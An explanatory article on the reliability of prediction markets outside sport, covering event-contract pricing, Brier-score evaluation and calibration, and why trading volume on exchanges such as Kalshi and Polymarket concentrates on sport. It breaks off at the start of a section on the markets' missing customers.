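# How reliable prediction markets are outside sports, and why their coverage narrows

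## How event contracts work and how a price is scored as a forecast

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. It therefore trades between 1 and 99 cents, and people commonly read the price as a probability, so 62 cents means a 62% chance. Before the term "prediction market" existed, organised markets in New York took bets on presidential elections from the 1880s to the 1940s (Crane and Strumpf, 2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*). In 1988, a small exchange at the University of Iowa came closer to that year's presidential vote shares than the opinion polls did. People can now trade on elections, inflation, tomorrow's temperature and many other subjects, but most trade on sport. On Kalshi, the dominant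 US exchange, sport accounted for two-thirds of all trades up to the end of 2025 (Le, 2026, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*). Judging whether prices on other subjects are reliable is harder, and first requires understanding what a price represents.

### One contract, several prices

On 7 May 2025, six days before the US government published its consumer price index for April, Kalshi had a contract on whether prices had risen by more than 0.3% over the month. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses this contract to explain how trading on Kalshi works. Traders could buy Yes, which would pay $1 if prices had risen by more than 0.3%, for 32 cents, or No, which would pay $1 if they had not, for 72 cents. The last trade in Yes was at 28 cents.

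These numbers come from an order book, the list of offers waiting to be accepted. Each offer names a side, a price and a quantity. The trader who posts it is called the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. Each new contract pairs a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No, and their payments add up to the $1 that the winner collects. No was available at 72 cents because a maker had offered to pay 28 cents for Yes. The best offer to buy Yes was 28 cents, and the best offer to sell it was 32 cents. The 4-cent gap is the bid–ask spread, and it is why buying both Yes and No would have cost $1.04 for a guaranteed $1 payout.

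The market's probability could be read in three ways. Kalshi's website shows the last trade as a percentage, so a visitor would have seen 28%. A taker buying Yes would have paid a price that implied 32%, and the midpoint was 30%. Someone who put the chance at 30% had no reason to accept either offer, and Kalshi's fee on takers slightly widened the range of estimates for which that was true. She could instead have become a maker, say by offering 30 cents for Yes. Her offer would have cut the best No price to 70 cents and, if anyone accepted it, saved her 2 cents a contract.

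The quantities matter as much as the prices. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was on sale at 32 cents, about 105 contracts, with another $3,336 at 33 cents. On the other side, $16.80 was available at the best price. The displayed probability follows the last trade, so one person buying one contract for 32 cents would have moved it from 28% to 32% without any news.

Researchers must choose which of these prices to test, and their choices differ. Bürgi and colleagues use the last trade before a contract closes and the last trade at each 24-hour step before that. They drop contracts with less than $1,000 of total trading or a final spread above 20 cents. Le uses individual trades at prices from 5 to 95 cents. Two studies of Kalshi's accuracy can therefore use rather different data.

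### The platforms

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that began with the 1988 election, let each trader invest at most $500. PredictIt, a somewhat larger political exchange, capped each trader at $850 per contract in 2016. Both have operated under no-action letters from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, in which the agency in effect promises not to act against a small exchange that stays within set terms. Kalshi obtained a full CFTC licence, with no limit on stakes, in November 2020 and opened in 2021. It added elections in October 2024 and sport in early 2025.

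Polymarket has two exchanges. The international one runs on a blockchain and takes cryptocurrency. It has been closed to Americans, at least officially, since 2022, when the company settled federal charges that it ran an unregistered derivatives market. The US one opened at the end of 2025, takes dollars, is regulated by the CFTC and lists a much narrower range of contracts, according to *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Associated Press, 2026).

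Hypermind is a play-money market, so its traders do not stake their own cash. This may hurt accuracy less than one would expect. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 entrants put probabilities on every American football game of the 2003 season. Two mock entrants copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and one from a play-money exchange, and they finished seventh and ninth. But football fans know a lot about football, and the result may not carry over to subjects where few people would trade without a cash reward.

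### When a price matches what traders believe

A 60-cent price does not necessarily mean that traders think, on average, that the event has a 60% chance, as Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. He imagined a large crowd of traders who care only about expected profit. Each has a fixed budget, unrelated to her opinion, and none is big enough to move the price. Such a trader puts her whole budget on Yes if her own probability is above the price and on No if it is below, however small the difference.

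At price p, a dollar buys 1/p Yes contracts or 1/(1 − p) No contracts. Every Yes needs a No opposite it, so the price can only settle where

(share of money on Yes) / p = (share of money on No) / (1 − p).

The two shares add up to 1, so the equation holds only if the share on Yes equals p. A 60-cent price therefore means that 60% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 60%. The price doesn't show how far above 60% their estimates are, or how far below it the other traders' estimates are.

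The average belief can consequently lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For p = 0.6 the two ends are easy to build:

- For the lowest average, let the 40% on the No side be certain the event will not happen, and let the 60% on the Yes side believe in a chance only a hair above 0.6. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- For the highest, let the 40% believe in a chance a hair below 0.6, and let the 60% be certain of Yes. The average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84.

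So a price of 60 cents is compatible with an average belief of 36% or of 84%. The range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%, and narrows towards the ends; at 95 cents it runs from about 90% to 99.75%. Manski concludes that prices near zero or one are very informative, which is true in percentage points but not in ratios. At 5 cents the average belief could be 0.25% or 9.75%, a 39-fold difference that matters a lot to anyone reading the price of a rare disaster.

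The obvious complaint is that nobody has met these crowds. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz both made it, replying to an earlier draft of Manski's paper. They also changed the traders. Real people rarely stake everything on a slight edge, so both papers gave traders some dislike of risk, and both found that one particular degree of it makes price and average belief coincide exactly. This is logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth less the richer one already is, in inverse proportion. A trader with wealth w and belief q then wants

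w × (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, a negative number meaning that she sells. Her demand grows in a straight line with the gap between her belief and the price. Add it up over the crowd and buying equals selling only where p is the average of q. Manski's strange first crowd, 40% at zero and 60% at 0.6, would trade at 36 cents if its members had logarithmic utility, and 36% is its average belief.

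The result requires that all traders have this utility function, that their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, and that they have nothing else riding on the event. It then holds for any distribution of beliefs. He and Treich (2017) later proved, in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, that no other utility function guarantees this equality for every distribution. If beliefs are spread symmetrically around 50%, the price also equals the average belief, at 50 cents, under any utility function that the traders share and that yields a single equilibrium.

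When the conditions fail, the price usually stays close to the average belief, according to the simulations in both replies. With beliefs spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the two were typically within one point of each other, except where traders were indifferent to risk. Gjerstad found gaps of less than a cent for hump-shaped distributions of beliefs and the degrees of risk aversion that economists had estimated from other data. Less cautious traders pull the price towards 50 cents, and more cautious ones push it away. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while about 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated what average belief would fit both facts under a range of assumptions and got answers from 54% to 59%.

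That is reassuring for mid-range prices, where they expected the match to be good anyway, but less so elsewhere. They warn about prices close to $0 or $1 and about beliefs that are unusually far apart. Their data also give different estimates of how cautious traders are. The football contest fits a coefficient of risk aversion near 5, while a survey of stock-market expectations fits 1 or 2, where 1 is logarithmic utility.

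The other conditions can fail too. If optimists are richer, the price will be above the average belief because it weights each trader's belief by wealth. Stakes outside the market can move the price more. Suppose every trader has logarithmic utility, the average belief is 60%, and each trader will gain half her trading wealth from outside the market if the event happens. She will want to sell Yes as insurance against the event not happening. In He and Treich's formula, the price falls to 0.6 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 50 cents, although nobody's belief has changed. A contract on a tariff or a rate cut could plausibly attract traders with such stakes.

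The best direct test is a laboratory experiment reported in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026). The experimenters gave each of 440 people a private hint about whether most marbles in an urn were blue, then had them trade on the answer in groups of 11. In groups that traded continuously through an open order book, closing prices did not differ significantly from the average belief that the hints justified. In groups that submitted sealed orders for a single clearing price, prices stayed nearer 50. Risk aversion, which is central to the theoretical argument, made no significant difference. At least two people in each group had a hint that settled the question, so pooling the hints would have revealed the answer. Yet in 90% of the order-book rounds, the price ended closer to the average belief than to the truth.

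A price can therefore accurately average traders' beliefs and still leave out much of what they collectively know. It can also reflect much of that knowledge without being an accurate average. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), called Manski's paper something of a red herring, arguing that advocates had only ever claimed that prices predict well. Researchers can check that claim against outcomes without surveying the traders.

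### Scoring prices against outcomes

The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q gets the best expected score by stating q, not by exaggerating or hedging. The football contest used a version of the same rule for that reason.

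Here are five invented contracts:

| Contract | Price | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.70 | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| C | 0.60 | No (0) | 0.36 |
| D | 0.20 | No (0) | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10 | No (0) | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.51, so the Brier score is 0.51 / 5 = 0.102. Contract C alone accounts for about 70% of the score, which shows how much one miss can affect the result in a small sample.

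Whether 0.102 is good depends on how hard the questions were. A skill score compares it with a simple baseline: skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score). Two of the five events happened, so one baseline is to forecast 40% every time. Its Brier score is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.102 / 0.24 = 0.575. This means the prices' Brier score was a little over half lower than the baseline's. Against a baseline of 50% every time, the skill score would be 0.592, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the score. The 40% baseline also makes the prices look slightly worse than they should, because nobody could have known in advance that 40% of the events would happen.

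Prices are calibrated if about 70% of all contracts priced at 70 cents pay out, and likewise at every other price. Checking calibration takes many contracts, and the raw counts overstate how many are independent. The 156,986 Yes prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data come from 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, and a single inflation figure settles every contract on that month's inflation.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In Le's data, 24% of Kalshi's weather contracts ended in Yes. A forecaster who says 24% for every contract is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182, and her skill against the base rate is zero. A second forecaster says 90% for a fifth of the contracts and 7.5% for the rest, and is right about both frequencies. She is also calibrated, and the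 overall rate is still 24%. But her Brier score is 0.074 and her skill is about 0.60, because her forecasts distinguish the contracts that are likely to end in Yes from those that are not.

The same arithmetic makes raw Brier scores misleading for comparisons across subjects. Political contracts on Kalshi ended in Yes 40.2% of the time, so a forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.240 on them. The same strategy gets a better score of 0.182 on weather contracts because their outcomes are more lopsided, even though it requires no more skill.

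### Prices that lean the same way

Bettors have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes and underpaid for likely ones, a calibration failure called the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues find it on Kalshi. Suppose contracts at 5 cents pay out 2% of the time. Buyers get back 2 cents for every 5 they spend, a 60% loss, yet the mispricing adds only (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009 to the Brier score. An exchange can therefore have an excellent Brier score even when its longshot prices are more than double what they should be.

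Several explanations can produce the same bias in prices, so finding the bias is not enough to identify its cause. Gjerstad, like He and Treich, derives it from traders who are a little less cautious than logarithmic utility implies. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model (*Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, 2009), the price reacts too weakly to information because people can invest only limited amounts. Bürgi and colleagues match Kalshi's prices well by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances.

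To measure the lean with a single number, Le fits a recalibration formula to past trades:

logit(P) = a + b · logit(price)

P is the actual probability of the event at that price, estimated from recorded outcomes. The logit of a probability x is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. If a = 0 and b = 1, prices need no correction.

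The slope b corrects prices that are too close to 50% or too far from it. When a is zero, the true odds are the odds implied by the price, raised to the power b. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3. If b is 2, the true odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%, and a 30-cent contract has a chance of about 16%. Prices are then too close to 50%, which is the favourite–longshot pattern. If b is 0.5, the 70-cent contract has a chance of only about 60%, and prices are too extreme. Le gives the example of a political contract on Kalshi priced at 70 cents a week before it closes, which the fitted slope turns into a chance of about 83%.

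The intercept a measures a general tilt towards Yes or No. If a is −0.2, events priced at 50 cents happen only 45% of the time. Le cautions that b has its plain meaning only when a is close to zero, and the 83% figure does not account for a. The estimates are calculated from trades, so a contract traded ten thousand times has far more influence on b than one traded twenty times. A slope for "politics" therefore mostly describes the heavily traded political questions.

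## What the platforms list and what people actually trade

A prediction market's coverage can mean the number of questions it lists, the amount people trade on each subject, the fees each subject brings in, or the trading a typical question attracts. These measures give very different results on Kalshi. Sport makes up about a quarter of the questions but brought in almost nine-tenths of the fees in 2025. Yet the typical political question has more trades than the typical sports question.

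### Four measures on one exchange

Le's data set has 210,608 Kalshi questions from July 2021 to the end of 2025. People can buy any number of $1 contracts on one question, so the table shows questions and contracts separately.

| Subject | Questions listed | Share of questions | Share of trades | Share of contracts traded | Median trades per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 55,637 | 26% | 67% | 76% | 76 |
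| Cryptocurrency | 76,181 | 36% | 10% | 4% | 35 |
| Finance and economics | 38,058 | 18% | 7% | 4% | 38 |
| Weather | 26,911 | 13% | 7% | 2% | 74 |
| Entertainment | 7,212 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 60 |
| Politics | 6,609 | 3% | 8% | 13% | 127 |

Cryptocurrency has the most questions, since an exchange can keep writing new ones about the price of bitcoin, but few people trade each one. Politics accounts for 3% of the questions but 13% of the contracts traded.

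Sports and political questions had nearly the same number of trades on average, at 776 and 741. The medians are far lower because a few huge events pull the averages up, especially in sport. Half of all the questions in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer. In one week of August 2025, the 20 biggest markets accounted for roughly 85% of all trading on Kalshi, and a single golf tournament accounted for just under a third, according to *Kalshi Volume Report*, from the industry newsletter The Event Horizon.

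Le's table probably understates sport. O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi Fee Revenue In 2025 Was $263.5 Million*, counted $22.88 billion of trading in 2025 alone, valuing each contract at $1. That is 36% more than Le counts for Kalshi's whole history, and most of the missing trades seem to be in sport. Le counts 12.7 billion sports contracts, while The Event Horizon's *Prediction Markets Have Big US Ambitions* (2026) puts sport at almost 87% of about $24 billion in 2025, or about $21 billion.

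Counts of listings vary even more. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that US exchanges listed about 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, a tiny fraction of Le's count. The two counts evidently measure different things, since an exchange can file one template with the regulator and then write many questions from it. Vixio's *Kalshi To Launch Sports Contracts Despite CFTC Review* (2025) describes a single filing, "will team win title", that covered championships in several leagues. Multi-part bets, by contrast, inflate the count. *How Big Is Kalshi's Combo Parlay Market Really* reports that Kalshi had generated roughly 37 million combinations of outcomes, most of which never traded. The number of listings is therefore a poor measure of coverage unless people trade them.

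On Polymarket's international exchange, by contrast, people traded more contracts on politics than on sport over the same period. Le's data, which include only settled questions, show 24.6 billion contracts on politics and 21.1 billion on sport. Sport had slightly more trades, 49.1 million against 45.7 million, and cryptocurrency had more than both combined, with 124.6 million. The median political question had 443 trades, compared with 64 for the median sports question. But Polymarket's coverage was narrower than Kalshi's in some subjects. It had 2,648 questions on finance, against Kalshi's 38,058, and almost nothing on weather.

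### How sport took over Kalshi

Kalshi offered no sports markets for its first three and a half years. Politics made up 90% of its trading volume in October and November 2024, around the presidential election, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026).

Sources disagree about when Kalshi began offering sports contracts. An article by the law firm Foley, *The CFTC Is Shaking Up Sports Betting's Legal Future* (2025), gives late December 2024, and SGI Europe, a sporting-goods trade publication, also gives December. The better-supported date is 24 January 2025, when Kalshi certified the contracts, according to another law firm, Cahill. Vixio reported on 23 January that Kalshi had filed its paperwork and was planning to launch. The December date probably refers to a competitor's launch. According to an appeal brief of October 2025,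 reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*, one of Kalshi's competitors began offering sports contracts in December 2024 and Kalshi followed in January.

Sport came to dominate trading on Kalshi only from mid-March 2025. SGI Europe found that sport took 39% of Kalshi's volume in the week of the February Super Bowl, but that week's total was only $68 million. In *Kalshi More Reliant On Sports Than DraftKings Or FanDuel, Data Shows*, O'Boyle (2025) analysed daily trades from 25 February to 17 May. Sport made up about a tenth of volume for the first three weeks. Its share was 75% from 18 March, the first full day of trading on single games in the college basketball tournament, and stayed high after the tournament ended. The football season then raised it to 90% for the last four months of the year.

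Fees lean slightly further towards sport. Kalshi's general fee on a taker is

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P),

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars, with the result rounded up to the next cent. A hundred contracts at 50 cents cost $1.75 in fees, and a hundred at 5 cents cost 34 cents. More sports contracts trade near 50 cents, so they bring in more per contract. O'Boyle applied the formula to Kalshi's 2025 trades and got $263.5 million in taker fees, of which $234.6 million, or 89%, came from sport. Elections and Federal Reserve decisions brought in most of the rest.

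### How the counting method changes the share

In September 2025, Kalshi introduced combos, which sportsbooks call parlays. A combo bundles several outcomes into one contract that pays only if all of them happen. Kalshi puts combos in a separate category in its data, "Exotics", so sport's share appears to fall if you count only the "Sports" category.

In May 2026 Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, said sport made up "something like 70%" of volume. In June its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said sport's share had been declining, but SGI Europe traced his claim to a query that left out combos. The table compares the possible counts for three periods in 2026. The May figures come from The Event Horizon's *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume*, the June figures from SGI Europe, and the September figures from Ramsey and Gouker (2026), *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records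 To Open Football Season*. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Sport alone | Combos | Sport plus combos | Sport's share with combos removed from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days to 12 May | 61% | 26% | 87% | 82% |
| Week of 8 June | 53% | 32% | 85% | 78% |
| Weekend of 12–13 September | 29% | 61% | 90% | 74% |

Combos belong with sport. All 100 rows of combo data that SGI Europe looked at were sports products, and *How Big Is Kalshi's Combo Parlay Market Really* puts the sports share at roughly 99.8%. But adding combos to sport at full volume creates a different problem.

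Most volume figures count each contract at its face value of $1, whatever the buyer paid. If someone pays $1 for a longshot combo that returns $100, that adds $100 to the volume, and whoever takes the other side puts up the remaining $99. As O'Boyle notes, most Kalshi users can only buy the Yes side of a combo, so institutional market makers put up the bulk of the money. On one record Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi's volume reached $3.01 billion. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that longshot combos made up 38% of that, or about $1.14 billion, though their buyers staked only $4.1 million. That averages a little over a third of a cent per contract.

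A hypothetical day of trading shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose takers buy 100 million combo contracts at 1 cent each and 20 million political contracts at 50 cents each, and pay Kalshi's general fee on both.

| Measure | Combos | Politics | Combos' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | $100 million | $20 million | 83% |
| Dollars paid by takers | $1 million | $10 million | 9% |
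| Taker fees | $69,300 | $350,000 | 17% |

Kalshi's fees fit this pattern. In 2025, it collected $3.7 million in fees on combos with a face value of $947.8 million, or about 0.4%, compared with an average of almost 1.2% for all trading. Over the record weekend in September 2026, when combos had become a large part of volume, it collected $35.8 million in fees on $5.83 billion, or about 0.6%.

Face value therefore overstates sport's share of trading on Kalshi, but even with every combo removed, sport had 74% to 82% of the remaining volume in the three periods above.

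### The weeks around the 2026 midterms

Politics gained little share of trading in November 2026, even though a national election is its best chance to do so. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reported that sport and combos made up about 85% of Kalshi's face-value volume in the 30 days before 20 November, which included election day, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%.

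Kalshi and Polymarket users traded a combined $2.7 billion on the midterms, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). That is less than Kalshi's volume on that one Saturday in September, although longshot combos accounted for much of the Saturday figure. Kalshi's own midterm total had passed $1.4 billion by 3 November, according to *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion* (Grigera Naón, 2026). That is about as much as the exchange traded on an average day in the third quarter, $1.5 billion, based on the quarterly volume of roughly $142 billion given in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

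Presidential races attract far more money than other races. Radde found $8.5 billion of trading on the 2024 elections, including $8 billion on the presidency. Radde also found $3.1 billion of trading on the 2028 election two years before the vote, more than on all the 2026 races together.

Polymarket's international exchange records every trade on a public blockchain, so analysts can add up what takers paid instead of the contracts' face value. TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026) used this method. In the 30 days to 2 November 2026, US election contracts made up 3.4% of the dollars traded, while sport and esports (competitive video games) made up 71%. The election contracts' share rose to 25% on the eve of the election. In the last month before the 2024 election, it had been 77%.

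That last figure matters because Polymarket used to be the main counterexample. In Pew's count from July 2024 to April 2026, sport made up 39% of volume there and politics 32%, against 80% and 4% on Kalshi. Those are face-value figures, so they don't compare directly with TickFoundry's. But TickFoundry's year-on-year numbers show the change. Between September–October 2025 and the same weeks of 2026, sport and esports rose from $18 million to $55 million a day, or from about 42% of the total to about 71%. Politics fell from $11.2 million to $6.8 million a day, even though 2026 had the midterms and the biggest race of autumn 2025 was for mayor of New York.

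### Broad exchanges and sports exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket's international exchange both started with other subjects and later moved into sport. They still list elections, economic data, weather, cryptocurrency prices and what public figures will say in speeches. Polymarket's international exchange also lists many one-off questions about celebrities, product launches and internet memes, and 42.5% of its questions in Le's data fit none of the standard subjects. It also has a geopolitics category, whereas US law lets the CFTC bar contracts on war, terrorism and assassination from the exchanges it regulates.

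Many newer American platforms began with sport. Polymarket's US exchange offered only sports markets from its opening in late 2025 until at least February 2026, and its app was listed in the sports section of Apple's App Store. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026) reports that combos accounted for nearly all of Polymarket US's weekly growth in late September 2026, and labels another exchange, Novig, "sports only". By February 2026, six sports-betting and fantasy-sports companies had also launched prediction-market products.

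Some platforms fall in between. OG, an app from the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com, lists financial, political and cultural contracts, but its chief executive called sport "the natural hub of prediction markets" at the launch. In early 2026 the apps of Robinhood, Coinbase and Gemini, which sell shares or cryptocurrency, generally put sport first among their event contracts. Contracts outside sport then rose from 15% of Robinhood customers' event-contract trading in the second quarter of 2026 to about 30% in the third, Gouker reports. Part of the increase may reflect the timing of the football World Cup, which made June Robinhood's busiest month.

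New exchanges therefore do not necessarily add coverage, since several may list the same football game without any of them listing a market on an inflation figure.

### Is coverage narrowing?

Non-sports markets have shrunk as a share of trading, but Kalshi's non-sports volume has grown a great deal, though by how much is uncertain. The Cryptonomist's *Kalshi non-sports volume tops $1B weekly for the first time* reports more than $1 billion for a week in May 2026, up from $35.2 million a year earlier. The $1 billion figure looks too high. Pew's figures imply that Kalshi traded about $15 billion in April, and in the 30 days to 12 May only 13% of its volume was neither sport nor combos. That works out at around $450 million a week, so the $1 billion figure probably counts some combos as non-sports. Even $450 million would be about 13 times the level of a year before.

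Growth continued after that. If trading outside sport and combos made up a tenth of Kalshi's third-quarter volume, as on the September weekend, it came to about $14 billion in three months, compared with a little over $3 billion in all of 2025. Trading in finance and economics could also have grown, even with a share somewhat below 1%. At the third quarter's pace, 1% of Kalshi's volume is about $470 million a month, while Le counts 677 million contracts on these subjects in the exchange's entire history up to the end of 2025.

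Political trading outside the presidential race has also grown, from about $500 million in the 2024 cycle to $2.7 billion in 2026, according to Radde's figures. Some of the increase is because far more states elect governors in midterm years and because the data begin only in July 2024. But trading on congressional races alone rose from $379 million to $1.9 billion.

Volume also undercounts subjects whose contracts stay open for a long time. Money staked on a football game is free within hours and can be staked again, adding to volume each time, while money staked on the 2028 election may sit for two years. Open interest, the value of the unsettled contracts people hold, does not count the same money repeatedly. In an undated analysis by the research firm Four Pillars that mentions events of December 2025, open interest was about 46% sport and 41% politics on Kalshi, and 21% sport and 54%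 politics on Polymarket. These figures predate the surge in combos and may have changed since, but they show that politics can hold much of the money on an exchange where it accounts for little of the trading.

The range of things people can trade keeps growing. US exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021, and 1,600 in 2025. In November 2026 Kalshi published plans to let users request new questions, such as the weather at a given place and hour, and ask market makers for a price (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights*). By the end of the month it was offering weather and concert contracts under the name Kalshi Cover. Listings like these may attract few traders. Only 4.9% of the combos Kalshi offered on what public figures would say ever traded.

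## Why trading concentrates on sports

An exchange can list almost any question, but it earns most of its money when people trade. Games suit that business because they settle quickly, so bettors can stake the same money again the next day. Quick settlement is only part of the explanation, since bets on tomorrow's temperature also settle within a day and few people make them.

### What a $100 stake earns the exchange

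At a price of P, a stake of S dollars buys S / P contracts, so Kalshi's general taker fee on the whole stake, ignoring rounding, is

(S / P) × 0.07 × P × (1 − P) = 0.07 × S × (1 − P).

Kalshi's trading fee on a $100 purchase is $6.30 if each contract costs 10 cents, $3.50 if it costs 50 cents and $0.70 if it costs 90 cents. Kalshi charges no additional fee at settlement.

A customer who puts $100 into 50-cent contracts on a game every day for a year pays 365 × $3.50 = $1,277.50 in fees. A customer who instead puts $100 into 50-cent contracts once, on a question that settles in a year, pays $3.50.

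The first figure holds only if the customer keeps adding money to her account, because her fees come to almost 13 times her stake. If she never adds money and pays the fees out of the original $100, each contract costs her 51.75 cents and, at fair prices, returns 50 cents on average, so her stake shrinks by about 3.4% a day. Averaged over many such customers, fees take half the money after three weeks and nearly all of it by the end of the year. The year-long contract takes $3.38 in fees from the same $100. The ratio is then about 30 to 1 instead of 365 to 1, which is still a strong reason to prefer games.

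Long contracts can still benefit an exchange. People can sell them before settlement, and each resale brings another fee. But trading tends to concentrate near the end. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Whitaker and Mazlish, 2024), an essay in Works in Progress, reports that 42% of the volume on the 2020 presidential election came in the last week before the vote. Exchanges can also earn interest on customers' money. *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026) describes this as one of Kalshi's sources of income and as Polymarket's main one in July 2026. If an exchange earned half a percentage point more in interest than it paid out, it would make 50 cents on $100 locked up for a year.

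Kalshi has changed its fees since it opened, but the changes don't alter this comparison much. At first it charged only takers. After April 2025 it began charging makers on some markets, at a flat 0.25 cents a contract. In July 2025 it switched to 0.0175 × C × P × (1 − P), a quarter of the taker fee, according to the trade publication InGame. Where that fee applies, the daily bets in the example could bring in up to $1,597, but O'Boyle notes that rebates and incentive payments often cancel out the fee. In August 2026 Kalshi also started charging makers on combos, at half the taker rate, according to *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026).

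Polymarket's US exchange uses a fee multiplier of 0.05, compared with Kalshi's 0.07. Its international exchange charged nothing on most markets until 2026. According to Burch, it now uses 0.03 for sport, 0.04 for politics and finance, and 0.07 for cryptocurrency, and charges nothing for geopolitics. A sports trade on the international exchange therefore brings in less than a political trade of the same size and price, so sport's advantage must come from how much people trade.

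### Why speed is not enough

Bettors seem to like quick results for their own sake. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found only £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples between two players ranked below 86th in the world. Betting during games is also becoming the most popular kind of sports betting, even though bookmakers tend to offer worse odds on it.

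But Kalshi offered many short-lived contracts before it added sports. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, which run to April 2025 and exclude hourly markets, contracts most commonly lasted 24 hours. Typical examples were contracts on the next day's high temperature in a city and the next day's most downloaded iPhone app. Yet weather has remained a small part of Kalshi's trading.

Sports come with an audience. Whitaker and Mazlish point out that people support teams before they place a bet, and that a season gives them a steady run of games to follow together. Presidential elections have a similar following but happen far less often. Scientific questions occasionally attract one too. When laboratories raced to replicate LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor, people followed the tests by live stream and traded on the result. Most questions that a health department or a trade ministry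 would like answered have no such following.

### A 97-cent contract and a year's wait

Locking up money also discourages the people who might correct a wrong price. Suppose a contract with a year to run costs 97 cents, and the true chance of Yes is 99%. A buyer gains 2 cents on average, a return of about 2.1%, or 1.8% after Kalshi's taker fee. If she can earn 3.5% on cash at no risk, she'll do better not to buy the contract, even though she knows the price is wrong.

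If her position earns no interest, an expected 99 cents in a year is worth 0.99 / 1.035, or 95.7 cents, today, so she won't pay more than that for Yes. No is worth 0.01 / 1.035, just under 1 cent, so she won't buy No unless Yes costs more than 99 cents. She has no reason to trade when Yes costs between 95.7 and 99 cents, and fees widen that range. The market could therefore show a 4% chance of No for months when the true chance was 1%, because traders who knew better wouldn't gain by correcting it. Page and Clemen (2013), whose work Bürgi and colleagues cite, used this kind of discounting to explain mispriced long-dated contracts on Intrade, an earlier exchange.

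Paying interest on positions removes most of the problem. In December 2026 Kalshi paid 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, down from 4.05% when it introduced the scheme. The trader now earns 3.5% whether or not she buys the contract, and the extra 2 cents from buying it bring her total return to about 5.3% after the fee. The rate can change at any time, and only US customers with an average balance of at least $250 qualify.

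Other platforms pay different rates. ForecastEx, an exchange owned by Interactive Brokers that lists mostly economic and climate questions, pays 3.14%, while Polymarket's US exchange and DraftKings pay nothing, according to InGame (2026). Polymarket's international exchange pays 4%, but only on selected contracts. In March 2026 Polymarket listed 13 eligible events, all political, including the 2028 presidential election, a ceasefire in Ukraine and whether Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027. The company pays this reward from its own treasury and says it is meant to keep "long-term pricing accurate".

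Even with interest, the trader must accept a 1% chance of losing her whole stake for a small gain, and she can't invest the same money in shares. Professional firms also object that they must put up the full price of every contract. Kalshi's clearing house has asked the CFTC to let a few large traders post less on some contracts, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*. If a firm had to post only half of the 97 cents, the same 2-cent gain would be a return of about 4% on the money it tied up.

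### The missing customers

Whitaker and Mazlish argue that most informative markets would stay small even without legal obstacles, because they lack natural customers. They divide traders in any market into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who trade to profit from better analysis.

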